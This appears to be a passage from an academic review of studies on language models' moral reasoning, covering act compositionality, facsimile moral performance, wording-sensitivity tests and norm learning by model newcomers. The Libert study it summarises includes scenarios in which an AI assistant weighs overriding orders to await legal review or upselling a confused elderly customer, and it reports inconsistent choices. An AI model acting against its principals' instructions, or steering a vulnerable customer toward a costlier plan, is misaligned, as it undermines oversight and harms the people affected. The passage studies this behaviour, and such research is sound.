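Particularists deny that we can always reach a verdict by adding up separate considerations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in ten recent models in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*. A model first chose the morally better of two people, each described by a single act. The researchers used about 1,700 such choices to rate 229 acts with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The model then compared people described by two acts each, and these comparisons gave every pair of acts its own rating.

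If models rate a pair of acts by simply adding the ratings of the two acts, those ratings should predict the rating of the pair. They did so fairly well, explaining 73 per cent of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since each pair appeared in only about 15 comparisons per model.

Zhang and colleagues also found that all ten models gave one outstanding act more weight in combination than its own rating predicted. Suppose one person ran into a burning building to save a stranger and once punched a friend in an argument, while another returned a lost wallet and helped a neighbour carry her shopping. Even when the ratings of the separate acts added up to about the same total, the models tended to rank people like the first above people like the second. The average difference was 35 Elo points, which by the usual formula means that people like the first would win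 about 55 per cent of direct comparisons.

Ratings of single acts explain most of the models' judgements of combinations, and at least part of the remainder follows a pattern, so the models neither just add ratings nor judge each combination afresh. This kind of limited interaction makes learning from examples feasible. However, the result is weak evidence against holism, which is about how features interact within a single case, as with the funny remark. Zhang and colleagues combined separate acts by one person, and returning a wallet remains a good deed whatever else the person has done.

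In the study, 25 people also made ten of the same comparisons. In five of these, one person's acts were much better overall, and 91 per cent of participants' choices matched the models' ranking. The other five compared someone who had done an outstanding act and a minor wrong with someone who had done two minor good deeds. All ten models ranked the same person higher every time, but only 62 per cent of participants' choices matched that ranking.

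A model that learns a community's morality ought to learn where the community is divided. If it gives the majority's answer with equal confidence on every question, it can mislead someone who wants to know what people think, even if it is right about the majority. But the rankings may make the models look more uniform than they are, because a model that preferred one person only slightly more often would still rank that person higher. Zhu and Lazar also cite Russo and colleagues (2026), who report gaps between the values people express and those that models express.

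### Right answers without stable judgement

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. They warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which they call the facsimile problem. Acceptable answers to familiar questions cannot rule this out, since the model's training data may include many discussions of similar cases.

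One way to look for imitation is to change a case and check whether the model's verdict changes when a relevant fact does and stays the same when only the wording does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran this test on nine models. Each model played an automated assistant that had to decide whether to act. In one scenario, the assistant monitors a leak at an industrial site and has orders to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it should intervene at once. In another, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the assistant is instructed to give her a link, though it could answer directly.

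The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and varied the stakes over five levels. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. At one level of stakes, changing the wording took Claude Sonnet 4.6 from choosing an action almost every time to almost never choosing it, a difference of 99 percentage points. Even for the steadiest model, the largest difference was 46 points.

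Higher stakes usually had a more sensible effect. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the model's choices either moved fairly consistently in one direction as the stakes rose or hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when it cost the customer a trivial amount, and 2 per cent when it cost half her monthly pension. The models therefore responded to a morally relevant fact, although irrelevant wording also affected them.

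Libert and colleagues also tested how models handle defeaters by adding information that settled each dilemma. In some versions of the data-policy scenario, the legal team reported that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. This removed the reason for answering her directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes chose to answer her anyway, and chose correctly in only about 72 per cent of the settled versions of this scenario. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in nearly all of them, but its choices in the unsettled versions were erratic. A model can therefore reliably recognise a decisive fact and still choose inconsistently when there isn't one.

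Libert and colleagues conclude that no current model follows a coherent policy across all three scenarios. That is a fair description of their results, but the scenarios were unusually likely to produce instability. The researchers designed them so that either choice would be defensible, and small influences matter most when the reasons are closely balanced. The experiment shows that the models are unstable, but it can't show that they are less stable than people, because the researchers tested no people. Human verdicts can also change when the facts of a case don't, as those of Railton's students did.

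The distinction between performance and competence matters more for some learning tasks than for others. If the aim is to predict a community's verdicts, a model that predicts them reliably has succeeded, whatever its reasons. Instability still matters because it makes the predictions unreliable. In normative learning, the reasons matter more, because a model that only imitates moral talk cannot be better than the talk it imitates.

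Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons, but they object to the claim that experiments have already shown models to be poor at moral reasoning. Their objection seems right about models' ability to identify moral considerations. A model that can list most of what matters in a dilemma has more than a set of acceptable verdicts, though it may not use that list when it has to act.

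### Telling a rule from a habit

So far the models have mostly drawn on what they learned in training. A newcomer to a community has to learn its rules as she goes, often from people who disapprove without explaining why. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether models can do this. They invented 48 arbitrary norms, such as using a made-up word in place of "because", so that no model could have encountered them in training as a community's rules.

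In the experiments, a small language model played a newcomer trying to answer difficult exam questions with help from two established members, also played by models. The members followed the norm themselves and shared their reasoning if the newcomer followed it too, but otherwise replied only "No response." The newcomer could see past exchanges, so it had examples of behaviour the members had accepted and behaviour they had rejected.

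The newcomer mostly failed to find the norm by remembering past exchanges, even when the researchers used a much stronger model for the newcomer. It did better when they added a separate component to work out the norm and edit its messages accordingly, though success varied greatly with the kind of norm.

The researchers then gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. For instance, everyone might have to use a smiley face, while one member also wrote only in lower case and another used a lot of exclamation marks. The newcomer tended to copy the habits along with the norm. One component described the community's rule as requiring four different symbols and words, but only one was the norm and the other three were habits.

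Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other members wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer still copied these habits, which left little room for the norm or the question. With the strongest component, its accuracy and its rate of following the norm each fell by more than half. Earlier studies found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. This comparison is indirect because Wynn and colleagues did not test children or adults themselves.

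The newcomer had enough evidence. It could have discounted anything that only one member did, or used the fact that members still answered messages without exclamation marks. A simple program could use this evidence to rule out candidates from a list of possible norms, provided that the right norm was on the list. The failure therefore shows that skill at imitating text does not automatically bring the kind of inference that Nichols attributes to children, not that learning such norms is intractable.

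Delphi's training data shows a limit of descriptive learning. Every example came with a judgement, so Delphi never had to work out which behaviour people cared about. Wynn's newcomer had to infer this from being excluded, and often failed, as did the agents in the NormGym experiments.

### Comparing moral and common-sense inference directly

To find out whether moral inference is harder for these models than common-sense inference, researchers would have to test the same models on matched cases of both. None of the studies above does this. Kilov and colleagues, for instance, hid morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, but did not run a matching test with common-sense facts, such as a flat battery in a story about a car. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether the models had trouble with moral inference or with picking out relevant facts of any kind.

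A matched test could use pairs of stories with the same structure, each with one important fact among the same number of other details. In one story, a woman turns the key in her car, but a mechanic took out the engine yesterday, and the model must judge whether the car will start. In the other, a man has promised to return his friend's car keys by six, but the friend has been drinking all afternoon and means to drive home, and the model must judge whether the man should return the keys on time. Researchers could vary the number of irrelevant details, the wording, and whether the important fact supports the opposite conclusion or only cancels the default. If accuracy fell by the same amount in both kinds of story, the difficulty would lie in handling exceptions in general. If it fell further in the moral stories, something about morality would be harder, at least for these models.

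Existing results suggest that much of the difficulty is not specific to morality. Libert and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of wording also altered models' scores on tests unrelated to morality. Wynn's newcomer failed to learn rules about symbols and made-up words, which have no moral content. And some moral judgements depend directly on common sense, like the one about the coin and the electric socket.

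The matched test would need an agreed answer for every story. The facts settle the answer for the car, but for the promise researchers would probably use the verdict of a large majority. That part of the test would therefore measure how well the models had learnt what people think. It could not show whether a model had come to judge better than the people who supplied the answers, because it would count any departure from their verdict as a mistake.
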